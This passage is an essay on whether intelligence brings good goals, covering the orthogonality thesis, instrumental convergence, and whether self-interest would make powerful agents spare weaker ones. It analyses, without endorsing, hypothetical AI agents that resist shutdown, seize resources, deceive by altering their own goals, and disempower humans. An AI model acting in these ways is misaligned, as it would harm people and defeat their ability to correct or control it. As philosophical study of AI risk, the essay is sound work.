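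In 2017, 21 laboratories repeated one of the original experiments, following a plan they had registered in advance. Among everyone who took part, hurried people gave 0.4 percentage points less than people who had to wait. In the original data, analysed the same way, hurried people gave 8.6 points more. When the researchers counted only people who had obeyed the time limits, hurried people gave about 10 points more, as the hypothesis predicted. But this excluded about two-thirds of the hurried group, who had missed the ten-second limit. If people who find the game confusing answer slowly and give less, leaving them out makes the hurried group look more generous even if hurrying changed nobody's decision.

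Later reviews disagree too. In 2016 Rand combined 67 studies with 17,647 participants, in which experimenters had encouraged either intuition or deliberation. Encouraging intuition raised cooperation by about 17 per cent when cooperating couldn't benefit the participant, and made no significant difference when it could. Amanda Kvarven and colleagues combined 82 experiments in 2020 and found a much weaker effect, which was no longer detectable when they excluded six experiments that told people to rely on emotion rather than reason. People given that instruction may guess that the experimenters want them to be generous.

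There is little good evidence that thinking harder makes people selfish, and hardly any that it makes them generous when they have nothing to gain. The evidence that reasoning increases cooperation is strongest for repeated games where cooperating benefits the player and partners can retaliate.

Even when reasoning helps two people cooperate, others may not benefit. If Anna and Ben keep to their agreement about pots, there will be more lobsters. But suppose they both sell undersized lobsters illegally, and an inspector offers each a reward for informing on the other. If they are far-sighted and expect to work together for years, they will both keep quiet, and the lobsters will be worse off. In the story that gave the prisoner's dilemma its name, the players who cooperate are likewise two criminals protecting each other from the police.

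## Can a highly intelligent agent have any goal at all?

Anna and Ben can use the same foresight to protect lobsters or to hide an illegal catch, depending on what they want. But an agent far more intelligent than either of them might see that some goals are too cruel or pointless to pursue. If so, intelligence would reduce harm by changing agents' goals, as well as by helping them foresee the results of their actions.

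Suppose an agent, human or artificial, manages thousands of chicken farms. It knows every fact about how the birds suffer, and it can predict how any change in their feed, lighting or space would affect them. But its only final goal is to produce as much cheap chicken as possible, and it doesn't mind the suffering. Philosophers disagree about whether such a manager could exist, and about whether it would stay callous as it became more intelligent.

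### What Bostrom claimed

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, defends the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal. By intelligence he means roughly instrumental rationality. If the thesis is right, the farm manager is possible. He includes "almost" to allow for a few odd cases: a very simple mind may be unable to hold a complicated goal, and an intelligent agent that badly wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

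As part of his case, Bostrom warns against generalising from humans. The philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill had nearly identical brains compared with the range of possible minds, even though their minds seem very different to us. Even an intelligent alien would have evolved, so it would probably care about food, injury or its offspring. A machine need not care about any of these. Bostrom imagines one whose only goal is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, and another whose only goal is to make as many paper clips as possible.

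The thesis goes back partly to the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume, who thought that beliefs alone can't motivate anyone to act. A man who believes it is raining takes an umbrella only if he also wants to stay dry. If Hume was right, the farm manager could believe anything about hens, even that hurting them is wrong, and still have no wish to spare them. Simon's description of reason as a gun for hire is a modern version of this idea.

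Many philosophers reject Hume's view, but Bostrom argues that the thesis could be true without it. Even if some beliefs do motivate people by themselves, a strong enough desire could outweigh them. A highly intelligent agent might also never acquire those beliefs. Or someone might build a machine that steers towards a goal without having anything like human beliefs and desires.

An intelligent agent would also have a reason to keep whatever final goal it has. In Dung's example, a footballer who wants his team to win has a reason not to let that goal change, because he might then join the other side. The farm manager can likewise foresee that if it came to care about hens, it would produce less chicken. This is a case of instrumental convergence, since agents with very different final goals would have the same reason to protect those goals.

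Bostrom allows exceptions. An agent whose goals are visible to others may do better by truly adopting the goal of keeping its promises, because others will then trust it and make deals with it. But this would do little for the hens, because they can't make deals.

### Possible, uncorrelated or improbable

Some people take the thesis to be a much stronger claim than the one Bostrom made. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on an effective altruism forum, reports a poll that asked readers what the thesis implies about intelligence and goals. Of 16 people, 14 answered that the two have no relationship or an extremely weak one. In a differently worded poll, 10 of 13 chose answers about what is theoretically possible. These samples are tiny, but they suggest that people use one name for different claims.

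There are three distinct claims about how intelligence relates to goals. The possibility claim is that a highly intelligent agent with bad goals could exist. The no-correlation claim is that, among the agents likely to exist, more intelligent agents are no more likely to have good goals than less intelligent ones. The improbability claim is that a highly intelligent agent would probably not have good goals. The table shows four imaginary worlds, each with 100 agents of ordinary intelligence and 100 highly intelligent ones.

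| World | Ordinary agents with good goals | Highly intelligent agents with good goals | Does the no-correlation claim hold? | Does the improbability claim hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 90 | No | No |
| B | 80 | 80 | Yes | No |
| C | 2 | 2 | Yes | Yes |
| D | 1 | 10 | No | Yes |

The possibility claim is true in all four worlds, since each contains at least ten highly intelligent agents with bad goals. It therefore doesn't help determine which of the four is most like the real world.

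Bostrom's arguments mainly support the possibility claim. He adds in a footnote that the thesis concerns what is logically possible, and that giving a superintelligent agent a chosen goal might be hard in practice. His point about human brains removes one reason to expect other minds to be humane, but it doesn't show how many would be. Hume's view goes a little further, because if reasoning can't create a desire, that rules out one possible cause of a correlation between intelligence and good goals.

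*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* lists several other causes that could lead intelligent machines to have good goals. The most important is that nearly all AI developers want machines that are safe for people. If good goals turn out to be about as easy to build in as bad ones, most intelligent machines will have them. An agent may also need some real social feeling to predict how people will behave.

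In *Orthogonality Thesis*, the AI-risk researcher Yudkowsky describes a stronger version, in which giving an agent a strange goal makes it no harder to build, except for any difficulty in achieving the goal. Suppose aliens offered people a million dollars for every paper clip. People would have no special trouble working out how to make a great many, so an agent that wanted paper clips for their own sake should be able to work this out too. If this is right, callousness would not make the farm manager worse at its job. But most managers could still be kind, because the people who build or hire them may prefer kind ones.

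Dung offers evidence from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to collect as much of a numerical reward as it can. Developers choose what earns the reward, and they can train a system to become excellent at earning almost any reward, including a pointless one. For example, video-game systems have learned to move in circles forever, collecting points instead of playing the game as intended. This gives the no-correlation claim some support for systems that learn this way. Dung leaves open whether a system could learn the full range of real-world skills no matter what earns the reward.

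Whether the improbability claim is true depends on how well developers can control what their systems come to want. Its supporters usually argue that hardly any possible goals are good for humans, so an agent with a goal picked at random would almost certainly have a bad one. But developers don't pick goals at random. Builders make houses even though nearly every way of piling up bricks fails to make one. The video-game systems show that developers sometimes fail to control what their systems want, but not how often they would fail with a more capable, carefully tested system.

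### If cruelty is wrong, would the manager find out and stop?

One objection to the possibility claim combines three ideas. The first is *moral realism*, the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. The second is that intelligent agents can discover these truths. The third is *internalism*, the view that anyone who sincerely judges an act to be wrong has some motive to avoid it. Suppose all three are right, and it is wrong to make hens suffer for cheap meat. A sufficiently intelligent agent managing a chicken farm where hens suffer for this reason would discover that this is wrong, judge its own conduct to be wrong and so have some motive to change it.

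In a 2020 survey of professional philosophers that Dung cites, 65 per cent of specialists in the nature of morality accepted or leaned towards realism, and 41 per cent towards internalism. If the two opinions were unrelated, about 27 per cent would hold both. The real share is probably lower, because realists are more likely than others to reject internalism.

Dung replies that internalism is a claim about what counts as a moral judgement, and can't be used to predict what an intelligent agent will do. His example is the amoralist, who can write excellent ethics papers and give good moral advice but feels no motivation to follow it. Some psychopaths may be like this. Internalists don't deny that such people exist, but they say that an amoralist who calls killing wrong isn't sincerely judging it to be wrong, and may only be reporting what other people call wrong.

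In the same way, no bachelor can have a wife, but this doesn't stop any man from marrying, only from being called a bachelor once he has. Likewise, if the farm manager writes a flawless essay on the wrongness of factory farming and then orders more cages, internalists must say that it never sincerely judged factory farming to be wrong, but the hens would be no better off.

Many internalists hold weaker views. Some think moral judgements motivate only people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, and others think they provide a motive that other desires can outweigh. The farm manager might not be psychologically normal, and its desire for cheap chicken might be stronger than any moral motive.

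A realist could answer that an agent unable to make sincere moral judgements is missing some truths, and so is less than perfectly intelligent. Bostrom can accept this. He allows that some moral facts may motivate anyone who fully grasps them, and that grasping them may take a faculty that prediction and planning don't require. A manager without that faculty would be less than fully rational in the philosopher's sense, but could still run the farms very well.

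### Could it think again about its goal?

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that people who fear superintelligent AI use "intelligence" in two senses. They criticize the argument that AI threatens human survival because it will become superintelligent and escape human control, and because any level of intelligence can go with any goal.

The premise about escaping control seems to need *general intelligence*, which is like human intelligence but greater, and includes the ability to step back from a task. For example, an adult playing chess with a small child may realise that the point is for both to have fun, and let the child win. The premise about goals is plausible for *instrumental intelligence*, which is skill at reaching a given goal. Müller and Cannon think each premise is true in its own sense of "intelligence", but that the two can't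 be combined because those senses differ.

Müller and Cannon give the example of a future machine that wants to win at the board game Go. People who worry about AI expect it to realise that it could rob a bank to bribe its opponent, or that it can't win if someone turns it off. These thoughts already go far beyond the game, yet the same people assume that the machine will never conclude that some things are more important than winning. Müller and Cannon see no good reason why its thinking would stop short of that conclusion.

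In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, the mathematician Häggström (2021) replies that the machine could think about its goal but would rarely change it, because its present goal is the only standard it has for judging other goals. When the farm manager asks whether it would be better to care about hens, "better" means "likely to produce more cheap chicken", so the answer is no.

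The manager can understand the claim that some things are more important than cheap chicken without accepting it. More intelligence makes an agent less likely to accept false claims, such as that the moon is made of green cheese. By the manager's standard, the claim about cheap chicken is also false, so intelligence might lead the manager to reject it.

Häggström describes a case in which an agent would change its goal. A more powerful machine tells a paper-clip maker to adopt the goal of preserving ecosystems. If the paper-clip maker refuses, the stronger machine will smash it and destroy every paper clip it can find, but if it agrees, the stronger machine will build and look after a mountain of 10¹⁷ paper clips. The paper-clip maker gives up its goal because that is the best way to get paper clips.

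Humans seem to change their goals for other reasons, and both defenders of the thesis try to explain why. Häggström suggests that people don't know clearly what they want, so they try out different aims and others easily influence them. Dung suggests that people's final goals may be basic drives, such as those for food and air, which they don't revise. Neither explanation fits well with a student who stops buying meat after a class on factory farming. She still needs to eat, but she seems to have acquired a new concern for chickens. Perhaps she had always wanted to avoid pointless cruelty and only now saw that this applied to buying meat, but it is hard to see how anyone could check.

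The same difficulty affects the argument about machines. A colleague asked Häggström why the paper-clip maker couldn't realise that ecosystems matter more and switch goals. He answered that a machine that switched would have had a different goal all along, something like "make paper clips until you find something worthier". But if every change of goal proves that the old goal was not final, no observation could count against the claim that final goals are stable. Häggström admits that his answer is somewhat circular, because it assumes that fixed final goals are possible. He also accepts that most of his reasoning fails if there are moral truths that any sufficiently intelligent agent would learn and then have to obey, though he doubts that there are.

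Häggström has shown that an agent can be intelligent and still keep one fixed goal, but not that intelligent agents will usually have goals of that kind. Müller and Cannon may be right that many would reconsider their goals. Even so, the farm manager could do a great deal of harm with only instrumental intelligence. Müller and Cannon themselves warn that highly capable instrumental AI could cause significant damage if people design or use it badly.

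### Working out what the goal means

In *Superintelligence as superethical*, the philosopher Petersen (2016) starts by pointing out that even a simple-sounding goal is unclear. An agent that wants as many paper clips as possible must decide whether staples count, whether a clip 20 nanometres long counts, and whether clips count if they will never hold paper because the agent has used up all the paper and all the people. The farm manager must similarly decide whether meat grown from cells is chicken, and whether a bird too diseased to eat counts towards its total. No programmer could settle all such questions in advance, so the agent would have to work out for itself what its final goal is.

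It is hard to see how an agent could choose its own final goal. If it uses a deeper goal as its standard, then that deeper goal was already its final goal, and if it has no standard, its choice is arbitrary. Petersen thinks the agent can avoid both problems by looking for coherence. It considers possible versions of its goal together with its beliefs about the world and the ways it could act, and adjusts them all until they fit. People seem to do something like this when they work out what they want from life.

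Petersen then argues that the search for coherence would extend beyond the agent's own goals. An agent's plans have to fit those of its future self, or it will undo its own work. Software can copy itself, so it will see no sharp line between its future self and a separate successor. It will also see that it is itself the successor of its designers, who gave it its goal for a purpose. If it asks why they wanted paper clips, it will conclude that they wanted useful ones. The designers' purposes are connected with other people's, and the agent has no obvious place to stop. It ends up looking for the goal that best fits the goals of all creatures, which he thinks is roughly what ethical reasoning is.

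Petersen puts the chance that superintelligent agents would automatically be ethical at about 30 per cent. He thinks each step of his argument is plausible, but that all the steps are much less likely to be true together. For example, if an argument has six independent steps that are each 82 per cent likely, the chance that all six are true is about 30 per cent. He accepts that his argument doesn't cover an agent whose goal is simple enough to specify exactly, such as making paperclips of one alloy, shape and size.

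The argument is least convincing when it moves from learning what others want to wanting it too. A detective can work out why a burglar chose a particular house without wanting the burglary to succeed. The farm manager would learn that its owners want chicken people can eat, so it would not fill warehouses with diseased birds. But the owners also want the chicken to be cheap, and they accept the hens' suffering. The hens didn't design the manager, so it could understand its makers' purposes perfectly without taking the hens' interests into account.

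Coherence alone would not make it do so either. Petersen cites the philosopher Allan Gibbard, who imagines a version of the cruel Roman emperor Caligula who is perfectly consistent and wants as much suffering in the world as possible. Petersen's argument therefore works only if the agent sees no real difference between its own goals and everyone else's. An agent might agree that the boundary between itself and its copies is blurred, and still see a clear difference between itself and a hen.

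### Values that come with intelligence

In the most recent objection, *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, the Brussels systems theorist Heylighen (2026) argues that separating intelligence from values is convenient in mathematics but unrealistic in practice. The two evolved together in living things. An animal's senses already pick out food and danger and ignore most of the rest, rather than recording everything and leaving the animal to decide afterwards what matters.

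Heylighen thinks any intelligence needs a filter of this kind, because there is too much to consider. A chess player has about 30 possible moves at each turn, and a game has about 60 turns, so there are 30⁶⁰, or about 4 × 10⁸⁸, possible games. That is more than the number of particles in the universe. The real world is much less orderly than chess, so an agent that tried to work out every consequence for a single goal would never finish. This is a form of the frame problem in AI. He thinks values solve it by marking a few things as relevant.

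Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, learn to predict text that people wrote. Heylighen argues that they pick up human values along with human knowledge, so the orthogonality thesis doesn't apply to them. A model asked to design a system that makes as many paper clips as possible will never propose human flesh as a raw material, because hardly anything in its training makes that a plausible next step.

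This is a serious objection to the no-correlation claim because it concerns agents that exist, but it is weaker against the possibility claim. An agent does need some way to ignore what is irrelevant, but that filter can serve a single narrow goal. Chess programs beat every human player by learning which moves are worth examining, and their only goal, if they have one, is to win. Heylighen could reply that chess is a closed world with fixed rules, and nobody has shown that a single goal would work equally well for running a company. But the farm manager could learn from experience that feed prices matter and the colour of the shed doesn't, without caring about hens.

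Even if Heylighen is right that intelligence can't develop without values, those values may be dangerous to others. A fox's values shape what it perceives, directing its attention to hens because it wants to eat them. Heylighen himself writes that natural selection promotes selfishness, though he gives this as a reason to fear AI less, since AI did not evolve by competing to survive.

Values learned from human writing wouldn't fully protect animals either. A plan to keep 30,000 chickens in one shed is a far more likely piece of text than a plan to turn people into paper clips, because companies write plans for such sheds every year. A system that learned its values from people's writing could therefore reject cannibalism and still design an efficient chicken farm.

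*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, an online essay, makes a different case for a link between intelligence and goals. It argues that among agents that compete and improve themselves, those whose goals lead them to become more intelligent and keep their options open should do better than the rest. If so, the most successful agents would tend to value intelligence itself rather than human morality or paper clips. The no-correlation claim would then be false in a broad sense, since intelligence would go with a particular kind of goal, but that goal would give humans and other animals no assurance of being treated well.

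The philosopher Peter Railton is more hopeful. According to Dung, Railton suggests that learning to respond to moral features of the world and learning to respond to other features may depend on each other. Part of his evidence is that psychopaths tend to have cognitive deficits. If he is right, highly intelligent agents would acquire moral abilities by default. Dung answers that being good at moral reasoning doesn't make an agent care about its conclusions. This reply is enough to defend the claim that a highly intelligent agent could have any goal. But if concern and understanding usually develop together, as they seem to in most children, highly intelligent agents without moral concern could be possible but rare.

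### What is the farm manager missing?

The manager may know everything about a hen's nerves and behaviour without knowing what her pain is like, perhaps because it has never felt pain. Knowing what pain is like would not necessarily make it care, since people who know this very well can be indifferent to pain in others, and a torturer relies on that knowledge. If moral realism and strong internalism are both true, the manager also doesn't know that its conduct is wrong, because knowing this would give it some motive to stop. But it can predict everything that happens on the farms without that moral knowledge, so getting better at prediction gives it no reason to acquire it.

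A highly intelligent agent with a strange goal might be irrational. It would be instrumentally rational, since it chooses the best means to its goal, but some philosophers think that goals themselves can be irrational. Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pains in the normal way, except that he never cares about pain on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over the mildest pain on any other day. Bostrom answers that such a man could still be excellent at planning, whether or not his indifference is irrational.

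Planning may be harder for him than it looks. Petersen discusses the philosopher Sharon Street's version of the case, in which a woman called Hortense books painful surgery for a Tuesday to save a little money on the anaesthetic. She knows that on Tuesday she will be horrified and cancel. She may have to hire thugs to drag her to the hospital, and she has to outwit a future self who knows everything she knows. These difficulties would give an intelligent Hortense a strong reason to find her indifference absurd.

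The farm manager has no such conflict, because it will never mind the hens' pain. It also isn't making an arbitrary exception the way Parfit's man does, since it cares about nobody's pain. A shopper who is horrified by cruelty to dogs but buys the cheapest pork is more like Parfit's man. If someone asks her what the difference is between a dog and a pig, she may find that she has no good answer. Reasoning can extend her concern to pigs because she already cares about dogs, but the manager has no concern for reasoning to extend.

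The manager is therefore best described as lacking concern. It also lacks wisdom, if wisdom includes regard for others. So if such a manager is possible, intelligence doesn't guarantee wisdom, and the strongest form of the limitation view is wrong.

A more moderate form survives, because one possible exception doesn't refute a tendency. A man who smokes every day until he is 100 shows only that smoking doesn't always kill people early. Most highly intelligent agents could still do less harm than others, as they would in world A. For the same reason, the independence view can't rely on the thesis alone. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) states the thesis cautiously, saying that training a very intelligent system doesn't guarantee that it will have any particular final goal, such as human welfare. To learn how such systems usually behave, we have to study how they acquire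 their goals.

A tendency for more intelligent agents to have better goals may also not be enough to reduce harm. In world A, 10 of the 100 highly intelligent agents have bad goals, compared with 80 of the 100 ordinary ones. Suppose every agent manages farms, and owners give each highly intelligent agent ten farms and each ordinary agent one. The highly intelligent agents with bad goals would then run 100 farms, while the ordinary agents with bad goals would run 80.

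## Would self-interest alone make a capable agent careful with weaker ones?

The manager who doesn't mind the hens' suffering might still treat them well if cruelty harmed its own interests. A selfish shopkeeper gives honest change because he wants his customers to come back. If self-interest works the same way between very unequal agents, a capable agent could be safe to live beside without caring about anyone, and greater intelligence would only help it see why it should behave well. So suppose an agent has no moral concern and treats weaker agents in whatever way best serves its final goal, such as making money, winning at chess or producing paper clips.

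### Why a chess player might rob a bank

The main reason to expect harm is instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different final goals would seek some of the same means. The computer scientist Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, describes a robot that wants only to win at chess. Like the Go machine that Müller and Cannon imagined, it has a reason to stop people from turning it off. It also has reasons to break into computers, because more computing power would improve its play, and to rob banks, because money would buy chess books and tutors. Such an agent will be motivated to get other agents' resources by "trade, manipulation, theft, domination, or murder".

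Bostrom developed the idea and argued that even a modest goal might not limit how many resources an agent seeks. An agent that wants exactly 32 paper clips could make them in a minute, then use any further resources to check that there are 32. Each check is worth less than the one before, but the agent has no reason to stop if it gives up nothing to get more resources.

Some of these means, such as learning Spanish or designing a better solar panel, harm nobody because they take nothing from the agent's neighbours. Acquiring land, energy or raw materials can harm others, who usually need them too.

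Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who was then head of AI at Meta, argued in 2023 that intelligence and the wish to dominate are separate. He expects people to stay in charge of machines smarter than they are, much as a leader can have brilliant staff who don't want his job. He may well be right, but an agent can take resources from others without wishing to dominate them. A developer who drains a marsh harms the frogs simply because she wants the land they live on. Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) makes a similar argument about machines, that space, time, energy and matter help with almost any goal, and that an agent without human values doesn't particularly care whom it hurts to get them. The staff in LeCun's example are safe to employ because they have other goals and respect their employer's property, and AI developers would have to build both into a machine.

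Human sociopaths have little or no conscience, so their behavior gives some idea of how well self-interest alone restrains an agent. Omohundro cites estimates that they make up 4 per cent of the population and 20 per cent of prisoners, which would make a sociopath about six times as likely as anyone else to be in prison. But in a country that imprisons 0.7 per cent of its people, only about 3.5 per cent of sociopaths would be in prison. Some of the others do harm and get away with it, but many presumably obey the law because the police are stronger than they are.

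### Does everyone want power?

Omohundro and Bostrom argued for this claim informally, and philosophers have since tried to make it exact. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Christian Tarsney asks what anyone could predict about an agent without knowing its final goals. He imagines an agent that is given goals at random, with no outcome favoured over any other, and that then chooses the best means to them. He measures its power by the range of outcomes it can bring about and how reliably it can do so.

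If one option lets an agent do everything a second option allows and more, the agent is more likely to take the first. If the first option also improves the agent's chances of getting what it wants, whatever that is, as extra money might, the agent will almost certainly take it. This gives most agents a reason to stay alive, because a living agent can still do nothing, as it would if dead, but can also act.

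Real choices are seldom so simple, because most options make some outcomes easier to reach and others harder. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. Option A lets the agent rule out any one of them and leaves the other three equally likely. Option B lets it raise the chance of one outcome to a half, with a one in six chance for each of the others. An agent that likes three outcomes and hates the fourth should take A, which guarantees an outcome it likes. An agent that cares about only one outcome should take B, which gives it a half chance of getting that outcome, compared with a third under A. So predicting which option the agent will take requires knowing something about its goals.

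The prediction that agents will seek power is firmer for an agent that could gain almost absolute power, since it could then bring about nearly any outcome it wanted. But the attempt may be too risky. Suppose an agent rates its present prospects at 90 out of 100, and a bid for absolute power would bring it 100 if it succeeded and 0 if it failed. It should try only if its chance of success is above 90 per cent, whereas an agent that rates its prospects at 10 needs only a chance above 10 per cent. Tarsney concludes that instrumental convergence may be little help in predicting how agents behave in a world like today's, where even the strongest can't hope for absolute power and seeking it is dangerous.

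Thorstad (2026) is more sceptical of the argument that power-seeking machines threaten human survival. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, he separates three claims: that power would help many agents reach their goals, that many agents will pursue it, and that many will pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. The argument needs the last claim, but he thinks its leading defenders have mostly supported the weaker ones. He says money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law.

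Much of Thorstad's paper concerns a theorem that Alexander Turner and colleagues published in 2021. In their model, an agent moves between states and collects rewards, and shutdown is a state it can never leave. Under most ways of assigning the rewards, the agent does better by avoiding shutdown because it can then reach more states. Thorstad objects that avoiding shutdown is not the same as seeking to disempower people. He also adds a "Dreamland" to the model, a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that an agent can enter but never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorem implies that most agents would tend to go there and stay. So either adding a Dreamland is an easy way to make agents harmless, or the number of states an agent can reach is a poor guide to what it will do.

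His last objection is about where goals come from. Suppose a man values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers would give him a robber's values, but that doesn't mean he could easily have become a robber. Likewise, an agent that learned its goals from good training may be unlikely to have the goals a random draw would give it. Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* assumes random desires and finds that an agent would tend to preserve them and leave less to chance. But according to Thorstad, Gallow also argues that disempowering humans might reduce an agent's options by leaving it fewer agents to deal with.

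These objections are strong as claims about what real agents will be like, but they are less reassuring about an agent assumed to have no moral concern. If Thorstad lost his regard for welfare, fairness and the law, only locks, guards and police would keep him from taking the bank's money.

### The price of an island

How well such obstacles work depends on how much stronger one side is. Imagine a large island that is thinking of invading a small one. The small island's land is worth £100 million to the invader. Trade between them is worth £20 million to the large island, and an invasion would end it. Conquering an equal would cost £240 million, but the cost falls in proportion to the large island's advantage, so an army three times as strong as the defenders' wins for a third of the price. If the advantage is a, invading pays better than trading when

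100 − 240/a > 20,

which means when a is greater than 3.

| Large island's advantage | Cost of war (£ million) | Net gain from invading (£ million) | Gain from trading (£ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (equal) | 240 | −140 | 20 |
| 2 | 120 | −20 | 20 |
| 3 | 80 | 20 | 20 |
| 6 | 40 | 60 | 20 |
| 24 | 10 | 90 | 20 |

When the large island's advantage is above 3, the small island can still try to bargain. At an advantage of 6, invading is worth £40 million more than trading, so a tribute of slightly more than £40 million would make peace the better choice for the large island. However strong the large island becomes, £80 million is enough, because an invader would lose the trade. If the land is worth as much to the small islanders as to the invader, they can therefore always afford to buy peace, but it may cost them four-fifths of what they have. They also have to trust the large island not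 to take the tribute and invade anyway.

The turning point moves if the other numbers change.

| What changes | Advantage above which invading pays |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 |
| The large island learns to make everything it used to buy from the small one | 2.4 |
| The large island learns to get twice as much out of the land | 1.3 |
| The large island finds a substitute that halves the land's value to it | 8 |
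| Two other partners, each worth £20 million, would stop trading with an invader | 6 |
| Four such partners would stop trading | Invading never pays |

Greater intelligence could make the large island more dangerous by giving it better weapons, better uses for the land or a way to do without its neighbour's goods. It could also make the large island less dangerous by helping it find a substitute for the land. Good reasoning therefore doesn't favour peace in general. But if the large island's advantage keeps growing and nothing else changes, that advantage will eventually pass 3.

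People who expect trade to protect the weak often appeal to comparative advantage, the principle that even someone who is better at everything can gain from trade. A surgeon who types faster than her secretary still gains by hiring him, because an hour of surgery is worth more than an hour of typing. Hiring him is therefore better for her than ignoring him, but the principle doesn't show that it is better than taking his property. The weaker party's work may also stop being worth what it costs. The United States had more than 20 million horses and mules around 1915 and only about 3 million by 1960, because tractors and lorries did their work more cheaply.

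Uncertainty can also protect the small island. Suppose the large island thinks its advantage is equally likely to be 2 or 6. Invading would then either lose £20 million or gain £60 million. The average gain is £20 million, which is no better than trading. If the large island were slightly more doubtful of its advantage, it would do better to trade. But if a spy discovered the true figure, the large island could invade only when its advantage was 6 and trade otherwise, which would raise its average gain to £40 million. Uncertainty therefore gives an agent less reason to be careful if it is good at finding things out.

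### Alone, among a few, or in a crowd

The small island would be safer if the large one could bind itself to keep its word. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) describes a selfish machine that could bind itself by changing its own final goal, a possibility Bostrom allowed. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, and a utility function is a numerical description of what an agent wants.) The machine promises to reward Alice if she is nice to it. Once she has been nice, it gains nothing by rewarding her. If she foresees this, she won't be nice, and the machine will be worse off. It could avoid this by making itself want to keep its promises, provided that Alice can see the change is real.

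The machine might also keep its word to protect a reputation for honesty, but Miller and colleagues point out that a single betrayal may be worth more than the reputation. A machine that can change its goals has less to lose by lying, since it can win back trust afterwards by making itself honest. Other agents have to worry, though, that the change is a trick or that a hidden program will later restore the old goal.

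The paper describes a machine in three environments. If it is by far the most powerful agent, it doesn't have to worry about how others treat it, so it keeps its original goal. If a few other agents are strong enough to matter, it will probably change its goal somewhat to get better treatment from them. If it is in a crowd of equals struggling to survive, it will give up almost everything it originally wanted, because any agent that is slightly worse at winning allies will die.

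Competition does not necessarily help the weak. A machine with no equals has no self-interested reason to spare weaker agents unless they are useful to it. A machine with a few strong rivals may spare them if a rival would defend them or would judge it by how it treats them. Where many agents are struggling to compete, they may be very trustworthy towards one another, but none can leave land or energy to those who offer nothing in return without falling behind, just as a farmer can't give his chickens much more room if his competitors don't. Weak agents would probably do best with a few strong neighbours who watch one another and have resources to spare.

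The machine could also bargain harder by changing its goal. In one of the paper's examples, two agents must agree how to split $100 or get nothing. If one would hate to receive less than $80, and the other knows this, the other will probably settle for $20. Two such agents would get nothing, so the tactic is risky against an equal who might use it too, and works best on someone who can't.

Miller and colleagues also consider a machine that has become the most powerful agent in the solar system but expects to meet others from elsewhere. It might treat life on Earth well to show those strangers what sort of agent it is. Earth receives about one part in two billion of the Sun's light, so a machine that could eventually collect all the rest would lose very little by leaving Earth its share, and even a small chance of impressing a powerful stranger might justify that loss. But the stranger might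 not care about life on Earth, or might mistake mercy for weakness. The machine would also start out on Earth, where sparing people's land and energy would hinder it much more than it would later.

### Those who can't strike back

In his 1751 enquiry into the principles of morals, Hume imagined rational creatures living among people but too weak in body and mind to ever "make us feel the effects of their resentment". He thought humanity would require people to treat them gently, but people would owe them no justice, and the creatures could own nothing that people wanted to take. On his account, rules of justice and property exist because they are useful, and the stronger side would gain nothing by following them here. He added that people are plainly in this position towards animals.

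Hume also saw that people can easily imagine themselves in this position towards other people. He wrote that Europeans' superiority over American Indians had tempted them to abandon all restraints of justice, and even of humanity. The compassion of the strong still protects Hume's weak creatures, but an agent with no moral concern would not have that compassion.

The philosopher David Gauthier tried to derive morality from self-interest in his 1986 book *Morals by Agreement*. He argued that people do better if they are disposed to cooperate with others who share that disposition than if they cheat whenever cheating would benefit them, provided that people can judge one another's dispositions fairly well. Such cooperation includes only those who can contribute to it, and Gauthier accepted that this excludes animals, the unborn and people born with severe disabilities. Many philosophers consider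 this a good reason to reject his account of morality, since almost everyone thinks such people matter. But his account plausibly predicts whom a purely self-interested agent would have reason to spare.

The island example shows why animals do so badly. People's advantage over chickens is so large that they lose almost nothing by taking everything from them. A hen can't offer tribute, go on strike or warn other hens about a farmer. She has something people want, but they get it by taking her eggs or killing her, so their usefulness has made chickens extremely numerous but short-lived. Honeybees fare better because a beekeeper needs a living, healthy colony. A prudent owner looks after animals only as far as their health is profitable. A sick cow gives less milk, but a chicken that can barely walk at six weeks old may still sell at a profit.

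Animals can also harm people without intending to. Bird flu spreads easily in crowded sheds and might cause a human pandemic, so even a selfish farmer has some reason to be careful. But the cheapest precautions may be to keep the birds indoors and kill the whole flock if one falls ill.

Animals do best when some people care about them and can punish those who don't. A man willing to kick a dog may hold back because its owner is watching. His self-interest protects the dog only because the owner cares about it.

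In *Are Intelligent Agents More Ethical?*, a reply to Scott Sumner, the blogger Peter McCluskey expects agents more capable than humans to cooperate with one another but worries that they may treat humans as humans treat chickens. He thinks people have widened their moral circle mainly when the benefits seemed to outweigh the burdens, with only modest help from principled altruism. Whether more capable agents keep humans in their moral circle may therefore depend on how burdensome humans are to deal with, or on whether the agents have altruistic goals.

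McCluskey also imagines a milder outcome. During his lifetime, parents have increasingly restricted their children's freedom to wander, almost like zookeepers who put their animals' safety before their happiness. He can easily imagine AI treating people the same way. An AI acting only out of self-interest might do this if humans were useful to it alive and likely to get hurt or cause trouble when left alone.

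The comparison with chickens is imperfect because humans can talk, make contracts, keep records and sabotage machines. Humans also start out stronger than the machines they build, as chickens never did with people, and can use that period to set the terms by passing laws and choosing the machines' goals. But a treaty that the small island signs while the two sides are equal will protect it later only if the large island still has a reason to keep the treaty when its advantage reaches 6.

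## Do language models behave better as they become more capable?

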